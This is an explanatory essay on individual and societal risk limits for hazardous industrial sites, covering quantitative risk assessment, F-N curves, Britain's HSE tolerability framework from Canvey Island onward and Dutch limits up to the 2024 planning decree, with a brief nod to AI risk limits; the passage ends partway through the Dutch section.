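# Individual and societal risk limits in major-hazard regulation, and their lessons for AI safety specifications

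## Two ways of measuring the risk of death from a hazardous site

Major-hazard regulation is the part of safety law that covers places where a single accident could kill many people: chemical plants, fuel depots, gas stores, and the pipelines and railways that carry dangerous goods. Norway alone has about 200 major-accident sites, according to *Guidelines for quantitative risk assessments of facilities handling hazardous substances* (Lager, 2026), a handbook for the Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection. Regulators accept some risk from such sites but expect the operator or an analyst to estimate it. In several countries, they compare the estimate with a numerical limit.

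*An overview of quantitative risk measures for loss of life* covers about 25 measures that such a limit could apply to, some of them for economic damage. Two matter most for the regulation of deadly accidents. Individual risk is the yearly probability that one specified or hypothetical person dies because of the hazard. Societal risk, or group risk, relates each possible death toll to the expected frequency of accidents at least that deadly. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, links individual risk to equity, the principle that nobody should bear a disproportionate share of the danger, and societal risk to the total effect on society. Britain and the Netherlands have based limits on both. Researchers and lawmakers now discussing numerical risk limits for advanced AI systems face the same choice of what to measure.

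### A site as a list of scenarios

Both measures come from the same calculation, a quantitative risk assessment. Analysts first list what could go wrong. In the Norwegian method, each item on the list starts with a "top event", usually an unintended leak, and then branches according to whether the gas disperses without igniting, burns or explodes. Analysts give each branch a probability, then multiply the yearly frequency of the leak by the probabilities along one path to get the yearly frequency of that scenario. They take the leak frequencies from the site's own records if these are good enough, and otherwise from generic models based on the site's equipment, in some cases down to individual valves and flanges.

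The analyst next estimates what each scenario does to people at each place nearby. *Loss of life estimation in flood risk assessment* (Jonkman, 2007), a Delft doctoral thesis whose formulas also cover chemical accidents and plane crashes, breaks this into steps. A release has an initial intensity, such as a heat output or an explosion pressure. A dispersion model gives the intensity that reaches a given place, and a dose-response function converts that local intensity into the fraction of people there who die.

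The result is in effect a table that lists, for each scenario i, its yearly frequency fᵢ and the chance pᵢ(x) that a person at each place x dies if the scenario happens. Individual and societal risk are two ways of adding up this table, and calculating societal risk also requires a map of where people are.

(A frequency is not quite a probability, since an event can happen more than once a year. For rare accidents the two numbers are almost equal and practitioners swap them freely, which Jonkman accepts for values much smaller than 1.)

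### Individual risk

The individual risk at a place is the sum, over all scenarios, of frequency times the chance of death there:

IR(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ · pᵢ(x)

Suppose a site has only two scenarios. A fire happens once in 10,000 years on average (10⁻⁴ a year) and would kill a person at a certain house with probability 0.05. A tank rupture happens once in a million years (10⁻⁶ a year) and would kill the same person with probability 0.8. The individual risk at the house is 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 + 10⁻⁶ × 0.8, or 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The rupture is much deadlier than the fire, but it contributes only about a seventh of the total.

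Risk depends on direction as well as distance. A gas plume is long and narrow, so a leak that could drift in any direction would reach a given house only some of the time. Lager gives the example of a leak with a frequency of 10⁻⁷ a year that could drift in ten equally likely directions. If the plumes do not overlap, a point inside one of them is exposed with a frequency of 10⁻⁸ a year. An analyst who simulates too few directions can therefore draw the danger zone too large.

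Analysts usually present the result as a map, with contours joining places with the same individual risk. In Norway, the 10⁻⁷ contour marks the outer edge of the zone where planners restrict building. Revised regulations will require major-accident sites to present such contours from January 2027.

The sum must include every scenario on the site. *Confusion over Risk Criteria* (Nicholls and Smith, 2020) describes a common mistake in which analysts study one event in detail and compare its risk with a limit meant for the whole site. Ten scenarios that each give a person a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would each pass a limit of 10⁻⁶, but the person's total risk would be 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the limit.

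### Whose risk it is

The formula does not yet specify who the person at x is. There are three quite different candidates, and the same site can look safe or dangerous depending on which one is used.

One way is to estimate the risk to an actual person, who goes to work, sleeps behind brick walls and might run away. Jonkman allows for this by multiplying by the fraction of time the person is present and by a further factor for evacuation. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sees limited use in such estimates. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains that people differ in age, health and habits, so everyone near the hazard would need a separate assessment, and it would be hard to learn anything useful from so many results. HSE also reads British law as letting it act on a possible danger before anyone is exposed to it.

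HSE instead uses a hypothetical person in a fixed relation to the hazard. For long-term exposure to chemicals, this might be a worker in good health who works exactly forty hours a week. One site can need several such people. For a nuclear plant, HSE's examples are a child who is always in the nearest dwelling, a person who regularly eats the local food most affected by the plant's discharges, and someone who stays at the worst spot throughout a release. Using a hypothetical person also closes a loophole that would let an employer keep each worker's exposure low by replacing workers after a short time, while the job itself stayed just as dangerous.

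The Dutch version, location-based risk, is the yearly probability of death for an unprotected person who is always present at a given place. Norway makes nearly the same assumption, that members of the public stay put and do not seek shelter. Lager admits that real people would behave differently, but prefers contours that do not depend on uncertain guesses about behaviour. That seems a reasonable trade-off for land-use planning, but it makes individual risk a property of the place, so an empty field and a block of flats on the same contour have the same value.

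The third candidate is the average member of a population. HSE reports that in the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from gas use (fire, explosion or carbon monoxide), averaged over everyone in Great Britain, was 1 in 1,510,000. That is below the one in a million that HSE treats as broadly acceptable. But some landlords skipped the safety checks on their heating systems, and their tenants, often young people, faced a greater risk than the average. Because this average is the expected number of deaths divided by the number of people, Jonkman classes it as a characteristic of societal risk, although it is usually called individual risk.

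### Societal risk and the F-N curve

For societal risk the analysts have to know how many people are where. The number of deaths in scenario i, written Nᵢ, is the number of people at each place times the chance of death there, added up over all places. The frequency of accidents with n or more deaths is then

F(n) = sum of fᵢ over all scenarios with Nᵢ ≥ n

The graph of F(n) against n is the F-N curve. Both axes are usually logarithmic, because the frequencies and the death tolls can each span several powers of ten.

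TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, from the same group of textbooks, builds an F-N curve from two accidents, one that kills 10 people and has a probability of 10⁻² a year, and one that kills 100 and has a probability of 10⁻³ a year. Both kill at least 10 people, so the curve is at 0.011 from n = 1 to n = 10. Only the larger accident kills more than 10, so the curve is at 0.001 from n = 11 to n = 100. Beyond 100 it is zero. An F-N curve built from a finite list of scenarios always descends in steps like this.

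Counting "n or more" deaths instead of exactly n keeps the cumulative curve nearly the same when an analyst splits one scenario into five slightly different ones. Each of the five looks rarer than the original, but the curve adds them back together. Risk matrices, the coloured grids of likelihood against severity that many industries use, generally lack this advantage. TU Delft notes that they leave out the cumulative effect of several possible events.

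The curve itself is only a way of drawing a probability distribution. Jonkman concludes that the various criticisms of F-N curves must really concern the limits people draw on the graph, which are a policy choice. Such a limit is usually a criterion line of the form

F(n) ≤ C/n^α

and a site complies if its curve stays on or below the line at every n to which the line applies. The constant C sets the height of the line and the exponent α its slope. With α = 1, an accident with ten times the deaths has to be ten times rarer. With α = 2 it has to be a hundred times rarer. TU Delft calls the first setting risk neutral and the second risk averse, the usual reason for the steeper line being that the public minds one accident with 1,000 deaths more than 1,000 accidents with one death each.

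The Netherlands adopted a line for industrial sites with C = 10⁻³ and α = 2. The maximum frequency is 10⁻⁵ a year for accidents with 10 or more deaths, 10⁻⁷ for 100 or more, and 10⁻⁹ for 1,000 or more. A line can also have cut-offs and apply only above a certain number of deaths or a certain frequency.

### Expected deaths from either measure

The expected number of deaths a year, which engineers often call the potential loss of life, is each scenario's frequency times its deaths, summed over all scenarios. It is also the one number that individual and societal risk have in common:

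E = Σᵢ fᵢ · Nᵢ = sum of individual risk over all people = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

The expected number of deaths per year is the sum of the yearly individual risks of everyone present. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, write this as individual risk times population density, integrated over the area. In a workplace where everyone runs the same risk, it reduces to the headcount times that risk, the form used in NTNU's *Risk metrics*. The total matches the one calculated from scenarios because it adds the same products of frequency and chance of death, grouped by person instead of by scenario.

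The expected number of deaths per year is the sum of the F-N curve's values, F(n), over all n. A scenario with 10 deaths counts in each of F(1) to F(10), so its frequency enters the sum ten times. In the TU Delft example, the sum is 10 × 0.011 + 90 × 0.001 = 0.2 deaths a year, which matches the direct calculation of 0.01 × 10 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.2.

Earlier authors had mostly asserted this equality or checked it numerically. Jonkman derives it for continuous distributions, then checks it in practice against an earlier comparison of the two routes by the Dutch risk researcher Ben Ale and colleagues, which covered a number of hazardous installations in the Netherlands. The two answers differed by orders of magnitude for some installations, and by a factor of about ten million for one. Part of the gap arose because the individual-risk route assumed people were unprotected, while the societal-risk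 route accounted for the protection of being indoors. That should make the individual-risk answer larger, but for some installations it was smaller. The comparison may have simplified the contours to circles and so underestimated the risk where people actually lived, Jonkman suspects, though without claiming a complete explanation. Jonkman sensibly recommends running both routes under the same assumptions first, as a consistency check, and only then letting the assumptions differ.

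Sources also disagree on what "societal risk" means. Nicholls and Smith list potential loss of life as a synonym and describe societal risk as a single figure, frequency times deaths. Others reserve the term for the whole curve. Unlike the curve, a single figure does not show whether the deaths come one at a time or all at once.

### Three sites with the same expected deaths

Three imaginary sites each have 0.01 expected deaths a year, or one per century on average. At each site, no person's individual risk may exceed 10⁻⁶ a year, and the F-N curve may not rise above 10⁻³/n² where n, the number of deaths, is 10 or more. These limits are Dutch, but any similar pair would do.

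| Site | People at risk | Each person's yearly risk | Deaths in each accident | Accidents per year | Individual limit | Criterion line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 10⁻² | exceeds it 100-fold | meets it |
| B | 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | meets it | exceeds it 100,000-fold |
| C | 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 10⁻² | meets it | meets it |

Site A could be a hundred small gas tanks, each beside the house of one person who lives alone. Each tank explodes with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, and the explosion kills the neighbour. Every neighbour's risk is a hundred times the limit. No accident kills more than one person, so F(10) is zero and the site does not breach the criterion line.

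Site B is a single large store of toxic gas with 10,000 people around it. Once in a million years it fails completely and kills all of them. Each person's risk is 10⁻⁶, exactly at the individual limit. The F-N curve is flat at 10⁻⁶ up to 10,000 deaths, where the line is at 10⁻³/10,000², or 10⁻¹¹, so the site exceeds the societal limit by a factor of 100,000. The curve complies at its left end, where the line is at 10⁻⁵ for 10 deaths. It crosses the line between 31 and 32 deaths.

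Site C has the same small tanks as site A, but it has 10,000 of them, and each explodes a hundred times less often. It passes both tests, though this depends on the line starting at 10 deaths. If the line extended down to a single death, it would allow only 10⁻³ fatal accidents a year. Sites A and C, which each have a fatal accident every hundred years on average, would both exceed that limit tenfold.

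In a fourth combination, all 100 people of site A would die in one accident with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year. The expected deaths would still be 0.01 a year, and the site would fail both tests, the second by a factor of 1,000. Expected deaths alone therefore cannot predict the result of either test.

Sites B and C are the more instructive pair because every resident has the same individual risk in both. Even a complete list of individual probabilities does not determine which deaths happen together. Jonkman's less artificial example compares a chemical plant with an airport. Each has 100 people living on each of the 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ individual-risk contours. An accident at the plant has a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year and reaches all three groups. It kills everyone in the nearest group, a tenth of the next and a hundredth of the farthest, for a total of 111 deaths. A plane crash hits only one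 group and kills all 100 of its members, but the crashes together have a frequency of 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The two sites have identical risk maps and expected deaths. If more people move in, however, the plant's curve extends to the right, towards larger accidents, while the airport's curve moves up, towards more frequent ones.

Whether deaths coincide can also matter within a single scenario. Suppose an accident has a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year and gives each of 100 people a one-in-ten chance of dying, so that each person's individual risk is 10⁻⁶ a year. If the deaths are independent, about 10 people die, and the F-N curve stays under the Dutch line. If everyone is in one shelter that fails one time in ten, either nobody dies or all 100 do, and accidents with 100 deaths have a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year, ten times the Dutch limit. Jonkman makes the general point that dependence between individual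 deaths changes the spread of the death toll but not its expected value, so it can determine whether a site meets a steep criterion line.

Conversely, a death count does not show who bears the risk. If the 100 people at site A live in a town of 10,000 whose other residents are in no danger, the town has the same expected deaths, F-N curve and average risk (10⁻⁶) as site C. Only the individual risk figures show that everyone at site C bears a small risk, while 100 people in site A's town bear all of it.

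The expected number of deaths can also rise with the number of hazards while each individual's risk stays the same. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a technical fault that causes a death with probability 10⁻⁵ a year. With 1,000 such cars on the road, the expected deaths are 0.01 a year. With 10 million, they are 100 a year, and the public may well object, although each owner's risk has not changed. If the crashes killed one person at a time, the expected total would reflect this increase, but an F-N limit on single accidents would not at large n.

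Each limit provides some of the protection of the other. If no more than 31 people are within reach of a site and each has a risk of at most 10⁻⁶ a year, the site stays under the Dutch line even in the worst case, where they all die in the same accident. With 32 people or more, the individual limit no longer guarantees this. The Dutch line also limits individual risk, but only weakly. It allows accidents with 10 or more deaths a total frequency of at most 10⁻⁵ a year, so nobody's risk from such accidents can exceed that. This is ten times the individual limit, and the line does not cap the risk from accidents that kill fewer than 10.

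## How Britain set its limits

Britain's limit on the risk of large accidents originated in a planning dispute over an island in the Thames estuary, and its limits on individual risk in a public inquiry into a nuclear power station. HSE brought the two together in 2001.

### Canvey Island

In the 1970s about 33,000 people lived on Canvey Island, close to a British Gas terminal and two tank farms for flammable liquids. Two oil companies also had permission to build refineries there. The local MP, Sir Bernard Braine, told the Commons that the only way off the island was by two roads that met at a single roundabout (Hansard, 1978). In July 1974 Braine had held up the business of the House with what he described as the longest backbench speech for over a century. The government then opened an inquiry into whether to withdraw permission for one of the refineries, and the inspector recommended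 withdrawing it. One of the inquiry's assessors also suggested studying all the area's risks together, including the chance that a fire or explosion at one site would spread to another.

Ministers put off the decision and asked for the study. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, an engineering reference work, describes it as the most comprehensive hazard assessment of non-nuclear installations in the United Kingdom. The Safety and Reliability Directorate of the UK Atomic Energy Authority did the technical work for HSE. The study took two years, cost £400,000 and covered a strip nine miles long. The team visited each installation, worked out what could go wrong, and estimated the probability and casualties of each accident. HSE told the team to err on the side of pessimism. None of the companies had systematically examined the few serious events that could hurt people in the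 surrounding community.

HSE published the results in June 1978. According to Braine, people in the area faced three times the national risk from industrial accidents, and the suggested improvements would cut the danger by half, perhaps by three-quarters. HSE also concluded that the new refineries, with some changes, would not add significantly to the risk and could go ahead. Braine called this "a lunatic conclusion". He also objected that the threefold figure was an average over the whole strip, and guessed that families next door to the gas terminal faced a risk ten times greater. The minister replied that the team had assessed selected districts, five of them on the island and fairly close to the installations, but Braine's complaint about averaging was sound.

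A second study followed in 1981, with a revised method and somewhat lower estimates. Nussey (1992) records that HSE gave its evidence to the Canvey inquiries using both individual and societal risk. HSE later estimated that, once the improvements were in place, the chance of an accident capable of causing more than 1,500 casualties was about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. Because of that judgement, the engineering estimate of 1 in 5,000 for Canvey became a yardstick for other places.

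### The nuclear inquiries and the individual limits

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) "formulate and publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of individual and social risk" from such stations, so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. Until then, most discussion of industrial risk had been among experts, some of whom thought that raising it in public only provoked objections. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after public comment and another inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point.

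HSE distinguished "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. People who tolerate a risk live with it for the sake of some benefit, but they do not regard it as negligible. They trust that someone is controlling it properly and expect further reductions where possible. An acceptable risk is one that people will take more or less as it is.

HSE derived its individual limits from risks that people already ran. It set the upper limit for workers at a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year, the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, faced higher risks. HSE thought the limit for members of the public near a large hazardous plant should be at least ten times lower, and settled on 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident.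 Below 1 in a million, broadly the yearly risk of electrocution at home, HSE thought it would be unreasonable to seek improvements that cost money.

Michael Barnes, who conducted the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted stricter figures. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the public limit for industry in general but adopted Barnes's 1 in 100,000 as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, where it thought the lower figure was broadly achievable. Barnes also proposed an average risk of 1 in 5,000 for the workers at a plant. HSE was willing to use this as a check for managers but not as a limit, because an operator could lower the average without making anybody safer by counting more staff who never work with radiation.

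HSE had less basis for setting a limit on large nuclear accidents. It thought the ideal measure would be total harm, including contaminated land and cancers that appear decades later, but nobody could calculate this. It therefore compared nuclear accidents with two dangers that Britain already lived with, Canvey Island and a flood over the Thames Barrier. The barrier's specification required the chance of a freak tide overtopping it to be below 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE inferred that society would tolerate a chance of at most about 1 in 1,000 a year for a major disaster it had little choice about, and that 1 in 5,000 was a better aim. It called the comparisons rough, which is fair, since it did not attach a common death toll to the two events.

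For comparison, HSE chose a nuclear accident that would cause 100 to 1,000 deaths, immediate or eventual. It calculated that 20 to 50 modern reactors together would have about the same chance as the Canvey installations of killing hundreds of people.

### From 1,500 casualties to 50 deaths

In 1991 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances, which advised HSE's parent commission, reported on the transport of dangerous goods by road and rail and through ports. The committee took its limit for communities near these routes from the second Canvey report. Under this limit, an accident with 500 deaths should happen no more often than once in 5,000 years. The committee drew a criterion line through that point with a slope of 1, or F(n) ≤ 0.1/n. A second line, a thousand times lower, marked the level at which it would treat the risk as negligible.

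Ten years later, in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE set a different limit for major industrial sites. It judged the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE traced this criterion to Canvey too, and cited the transport committee's endorsement, but it gave no reason in that passage for the change from 500 deaths to 50. With a slope of 1, the newer point gives the line 0.01/n, which is ten times stricter than the 1991 line at every death toll. The older line would have allowed 50 deaths as often as once in 500 years. The original figure of 1,500 casualties does not fit either version neatly, because casualties can include the injured.

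The 2001 criterion is still far looser than the Dutch line, which at 50 deaths allows only one five-hundredth of the frequency. HSE meant its criterion for a single major industrial activity, such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one location. It was thinking particularly of hazards that society has some choice about accepting, such as a chemical works that continues to operate next to a housing estate. HSE warned that the figure might not be valid for burst dams or for crushes in sports stadiums.

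### Three regions and a duty to do more

The limits divide risks into three regions. The unacceptable region lies above the upper limit. HSE would rule out an activity there whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. HSE's example of an exception is the emergency services, who may have to run such risks for a short time to save lives. The broadly acceptable region lies below 1 in a million. HSE does not usually ask operators to reduce risks further there, although they still have a legal duty to take any reasonably practicable precaution.

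The tolerable region lies between these two. A risk there is tolerable only if the operator assesses it properly, reviews it periodically and keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In HSE's terms, the upper limit rests mainly on equity, and the balancing below it rests mainly on utility.

The meaning of ALARP comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may decline a precaution only by showing that this sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution that costs slightly more than its estimated benefit is therefore still compulsory.

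In most cases nobody needs to calculate this balance. HSE expects every operator to follow established good practice as a minimum, whatever the risk estimates, and has found that this usually controls the risk well enough. Where it does not, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, describes a rough test. The inspector divides the cost of a measure by the number of deaths it would prevent, then divides the result by the value of preventing one death, which the guidance puts at about £1 million.

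Suppose a safety system costs £3 million and would reduce expected deaths by 0.02 a year for 25 years, or half a death in all. That is £6 million per death prevented, six times the value assigned to preventing one. If the site's risk is close to broadly acceptable, the operator could probably decline to install the system, because a cost of one or two times the benefit is enough to argue disproportion. If the risk is close to unacceptable, the cost would have to be at least ten times the benefit, so the operator would have to install it. HSE acknowledges that accident frequencies can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so inspectors can use the arithmetic to inform their judgement but hardly to replace it.

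Inspectors consider individual and societal risk separately in this test, and the operator must adopt any measure that is reasonably practicable on either basis. A site may therefore have to spend money to reduce its societal risk even when that risk is well below the limit.

### The regulator's reasons for using both

In explaining the upper boundary, HSE said it needed both measures because a risk can be unacceptable either for what it does to one exposed person or for the repercussions of an event for wider society. A high individual risk will usually provoke societal concern as well, if only because it seems unfair. But societal concern can also arise when individual risk is low. A hazard with a low average risk may fall unfairly on children, the elderly or unusually susceptible people, and small risks to many people can add up to a total that the public rejects, as it may do after a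 railway disaster.

"Societal concern" here is broader than societal risk, because it also covers public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator. So only part of HSE's argument supports a limit on the F-N curve. The railway example supports one up to a point, but the concern for vulnerable groups does not. HSE acknowledged that there were no generally agreed weights for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person, or for the special dread of cancer.

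HSE also wrote that the individual limits "rarely bite", and gave two reasons. Societal concerns often matter far more in deciding whether a risk is unacceptable, and the limits come from the activities hardest to control, so most British industries do much better. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death at work was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, forestry and related work, 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,438 in construction, all far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. However, these are averages for whole industries, and HSE had based the limit on the riskier groups within them, such as roofworkers and coalface miners.

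If every accident would kill the same 50 neighbours, Britain's societal limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident with 50 deaths adds nothing, because the individual limit for members of the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, is already stricter. Suppose instead that a toxic cloud could drift in any of ten directions, with a different group of 50 people living in each, and that it kills each group with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. Every resident is then exactly at the individual limit, but the total frequency of an accident with 50 deaths is 1 in 1,000 a year, five times the societal limit.

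### Advice on new building

HSE uses lower thresholds when a local authority asks whether to allow new building near a hazardous site. Refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with altering a plant or moving people out. HSE's report did not support removing the existing homes on Canvey Island, and HSE did not object to some infill housing among them, according to Hansard's *Canvey Island and Thurrock*.

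According to Nussey, this advice rested mainly on professional judgement in the 1970s and early 1980s. In 1989 HSE published numerical criteria based on the yearly probability that a hypothetical resident receives a "dangerous dose", or worse, of heat, blast pressure or toxic gas. Such a dose could kill susceptible people and would cause severe distress or injury to most others. Using a dangerous dose means analysts don't have to model how people differ in sensitivity, but it makes the figures hard to compare with a risk of death. HSE's 2001 account is inconsistent, introducing the criteria in terms of a dangerous dose but then stating the thresholds for housing as risks of death.

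The calculation produces contours around the site at 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million a year. *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009), an overview from within HSE, explains that these form the inner, middle and outer zones of the planning advice. HSE advises against any significant housing development where a resident's risk is above 10 in a million and does not object where it is below 1 in a million. In between, it considers more closely the size of the development, the number of people and their vulnerability. HSE treats schools, hospitals and old people's homes more strictly, and the lowest threshold, about 0.3 in a million, applies to developments with many highly susceptible people.

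HSE uses the type and size of a development in place of a calculation of societal risk. It gives the example of a supermarket at a place where a resident's risk would be 1 in 100,000 a year. Each shopper spends so little time there that their own risk is very small, but an accident during opening hours could be a disaster. HSE therefore keeps the risk figure for a resident and converts the supermarket into an equivalent number of houses. At peak times, 100 people in a shop, pub or restaurant count as 10 houses, and so do 25 people in a hotel. HSE gives special consideration to large shops, tower blocks and other buildings that are hard to evacuate.

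The method is quick and inexpensive, which was probably necessary because HSE dealt with more than 5,000 cases in the 15 years to 1992. Its weakness is that it assesses each proposal separately. O'Donnell notes that the advice considers the people in the new building but not those already living around the site. A hundred small developments could each pass while the number of people within reach of a single accident kept growing, an increase that an F-N curve would show.

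### The sites above the societal limit

The Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations, which came into force in 1999, required operators of the largest sites to report how likely major accidents were, how far the effects could reach and how many people they could affect. HSE used this information to estimate the societal risk around all of Britain's major-hazard sites. O'Donnell reported that about 50 of the roughly 1,400 sites exceeded the 2001 criterion. O'Donnell describes the criterion as an accident that could "harm" 50 or more people once in 5,000 years, but the 2001 wording refers to deaths. If the estimates included injuries, fewer than 50 sites would have exceeded HSE's limit.

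In a 2007 government consultation, a large majority of respondents wanted societal risk considered in planning decisions and in safety measures at the sites. The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot had added to the pressure for this change. HSE began trials with three local authorities, whose areas contained seven major-hazard sites. For each site it estimated societal risk twice, for the present population and for the population expected under local development plans. It considered using F-N lines with a slope of 1 as guidelines, and maps of the expected deaths per year in each hectare. It expected to extend most of the societal-risk advice to twice the distance within which planners already had to consult it. HSE planned to introduce the new approach in 2010/11 if other government departments agreed.

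Eight years later, there was still no agreement for land-use planning. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, report that the government had yet to decide how to put societal risk into practice. As safety consultants, they had found that planners did use it in some situations, such as near schools and hospitals. The chemical industry had objected that very strict criteria could put British businesses at a disadvantage in the world market.

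For existing sites, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which Stanley and colleagues date to 2012, extended the single point into a line with a slope of 1 and set the broadly acceptable boundary a hundred times lower. The guidance also converted the upper line into a total of 75,000, presumably in deaths per million years, or 0.075 expected deaths a year. That figure is the sum of 0.01/n for n from 1 to 1,000 deaths.

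Under the same guidance, HSE's policy was not to enforce risk reduction where the risk was purely societal. Operators were to take cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily, and larger reductions could wait until old plant reached the end of its life. HSE also labelled the region above the line "uncomfortably high" instead of unacceptable. A site could therefore exceed HSE's 2001 limit for intolerable risk without having to reduce its risk on that ground alone. This is hard to reconcile with the 2001 wording and suggests that, in practice, HSE used the societal figure more as a signal for closer attention than as a limit. HSE has since withdrawn the guidance.

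### What HSE uses in 2025 and 2026

The 2001 framework is still in force. In June 2025 HSE announced that it was moving the framework from *Reducing risks, protecting people* to web pages and that it did not intend to change the principles. The original document is now in the National Archives. HSE is also reviewing the ALARP guidelines it wrote for its inspectors in 2001.

In separate guidance last updated in April 2023, HSE still refers inspectors of hazardous installations to the 2001 framework and tells them to consider both individual and societal risk. In its current general account of its work, HSE emphasises that the law sets goals for operators and generally lets them decide how to meet them, though some activities of particular societal concern need HSE's consent.

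A larger change may come from the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define a national standard for the tolerability of risk. It said the standard would help correct an overly conservative culture and provide a benchmark for applying ALARP proportionately. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025), the lawyer Lloyd Nail expects the taskforce's recommendation on the test of gross disproportion to matter well beyond nuclear power. The government is taking forward all of the taskforce's recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

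## How the Netherlands set its limits and changed them in 2024

The Dutch criterion line for societal risk, F(n) ≤ 10⁻³/n², began as a rule for filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). In the 1980s many Dutch motorists drove on LPG, which the stations kept in pressurised tanks, sometimes close to houses. *How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008), a Delft doctoral thesis on industrial and flood safety, traces the line to these stations. The government later applied it to all sites under the Seveso Directive, the European law on major industrial accidents, so a filling station and a large chemical works had the same limit. Engineers have also derived a line of this form from a national budget for accidental deaths.

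### From filling stations to a national policy

In 1807 a ship carrying gunpowder exploded in Leiden and killed more than 150 people. According to Jongejan, this led Louis Napoleon, who then ruled the Netherlands, to issue a decree on the licensing and location of hazardous businesses, which later became the Factory Law of 1875. Numerical limits came much later. Jongejan dates the foundations of the modern policy to *Premises for Risk Management*, a document the government presented to parliament in 1989.

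European law did not require the Dutch to use probabilities, because the first Seveso Directive, of 1982, and its 1996 replacement left member states considerable freedom. Germany chose what Jongejan calls an effect-based approach, in which the regulator judges a site by the consequences of a few reference accidents. The Netherlands and Britain chose a risk-based approach, which covers a wide range of accidents and accounts for how likely each one is.

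The Dutch individual limit of 10⁻⁶ a year has a more accidental history. Jongejan cites research that traced the figure to an American cancer study by two researchers who needed a number for "negligible risk". They proposed 10⁻⁷, but the US Environmental Protection Agency chose 10⁻⁶, which then spread through American health and safety rules and eventually to other countries. Jongejan adds that 10⁻⁶ is roughly 1% of the yearly death rate in the age group least likely to die. This comparison makes the limit easier to defend, but doesn't explain why the share should be 1% rather than 10%.

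In 1996 interim rules set a separate line for the transport of dangerous goods, per kilometre of route. An attempt to apply the line for industrial sites to airports failed, probably because a busy airport beside a large city would struggle to show that it met the limit. In October 1992 a cargo plane crashed into blocks of flats in Amsterdam and killed 39 people on the ground. Under the line for industrial sites, accidents with 39 or more deaths may have a total frequency of about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or once in 1.5 million years. At an airport with 400,000 flights a year, the chance of such a crash would have to be below about 1.6 in a trillion per flight.

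### Enschede and the 2004 decree

On 13 May 2000 a fireworks store exploded in Enschede and killed 22 people. Jongejan writes that the public was outraged to discover that such a dangerous business stood in a densely populated area. At the time the 10⁻⁶ limit was government policy but had no legal status of its own.

The government brought in a new fireworks decree in 2002 and put the general limits into law in 2004, in the External Safety Decree. ("External safety" is the Dutch term for the safety of people outside a hazardous site.) The official gazette, the Staatscourant (2002), had already published definitions for such a decree. These defined societal risk as the cumulative yearly chance that at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people die because they are within reach of an accident at the site, but used the term "limit value" only for location-based risk.

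The 2004 decree kept this difference in status. An authority had to refuse permission for a new development, or for changes to a plant, if vulnerable buildings would lie inside the 10⁻⁶ contour. Vulnerable buildings included hospitals, schools and housing with more than two homes per hectare. The criterion line, which started at 10 deaths, was only a reference value. An authority could allow a site to exceed it but had to justify the decision. A municipality therefore could not approve a housing estate where the location-based risk was 2 × 10⁻⁶, twice the limit, but it could approve a block of flats that raised societal risk to ten times the reference value if it explained why.

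Dutch law now relies mainly on distance to protect people from fireworks, the hazard that had caused the disaster. Municipalities must keep a fixed-size zone around the larger stores free of homes and other vulnerable buildings, with few exceptions, however unlikely an explosion may be. This rule is effect-based, although the Dutch system is largely risk-based. But in 2026 the infrastructure ministry acknowledged that it had no complete overview of the country's fireworks stores. Many of those holding up to 10,000 kg are in residential areas. The ministry proposed adding these smaller stores to the national register of hazardous activities, partly because the emergency services had asked it to.

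### The individual limit since 2024

The Environment and Planning Act, which brought most Dutch planning and environmental law together, took effect on 1 January 2024. The risk limits are now in one of its implementing decrees, the Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving (Bkl), or decree on the quality of the living environment. IPLO, a government information service, publishes a working text of the decree as *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2024). The relevant articles set out what municipalities must do when they draw up the local plan that determines what people may build and where.

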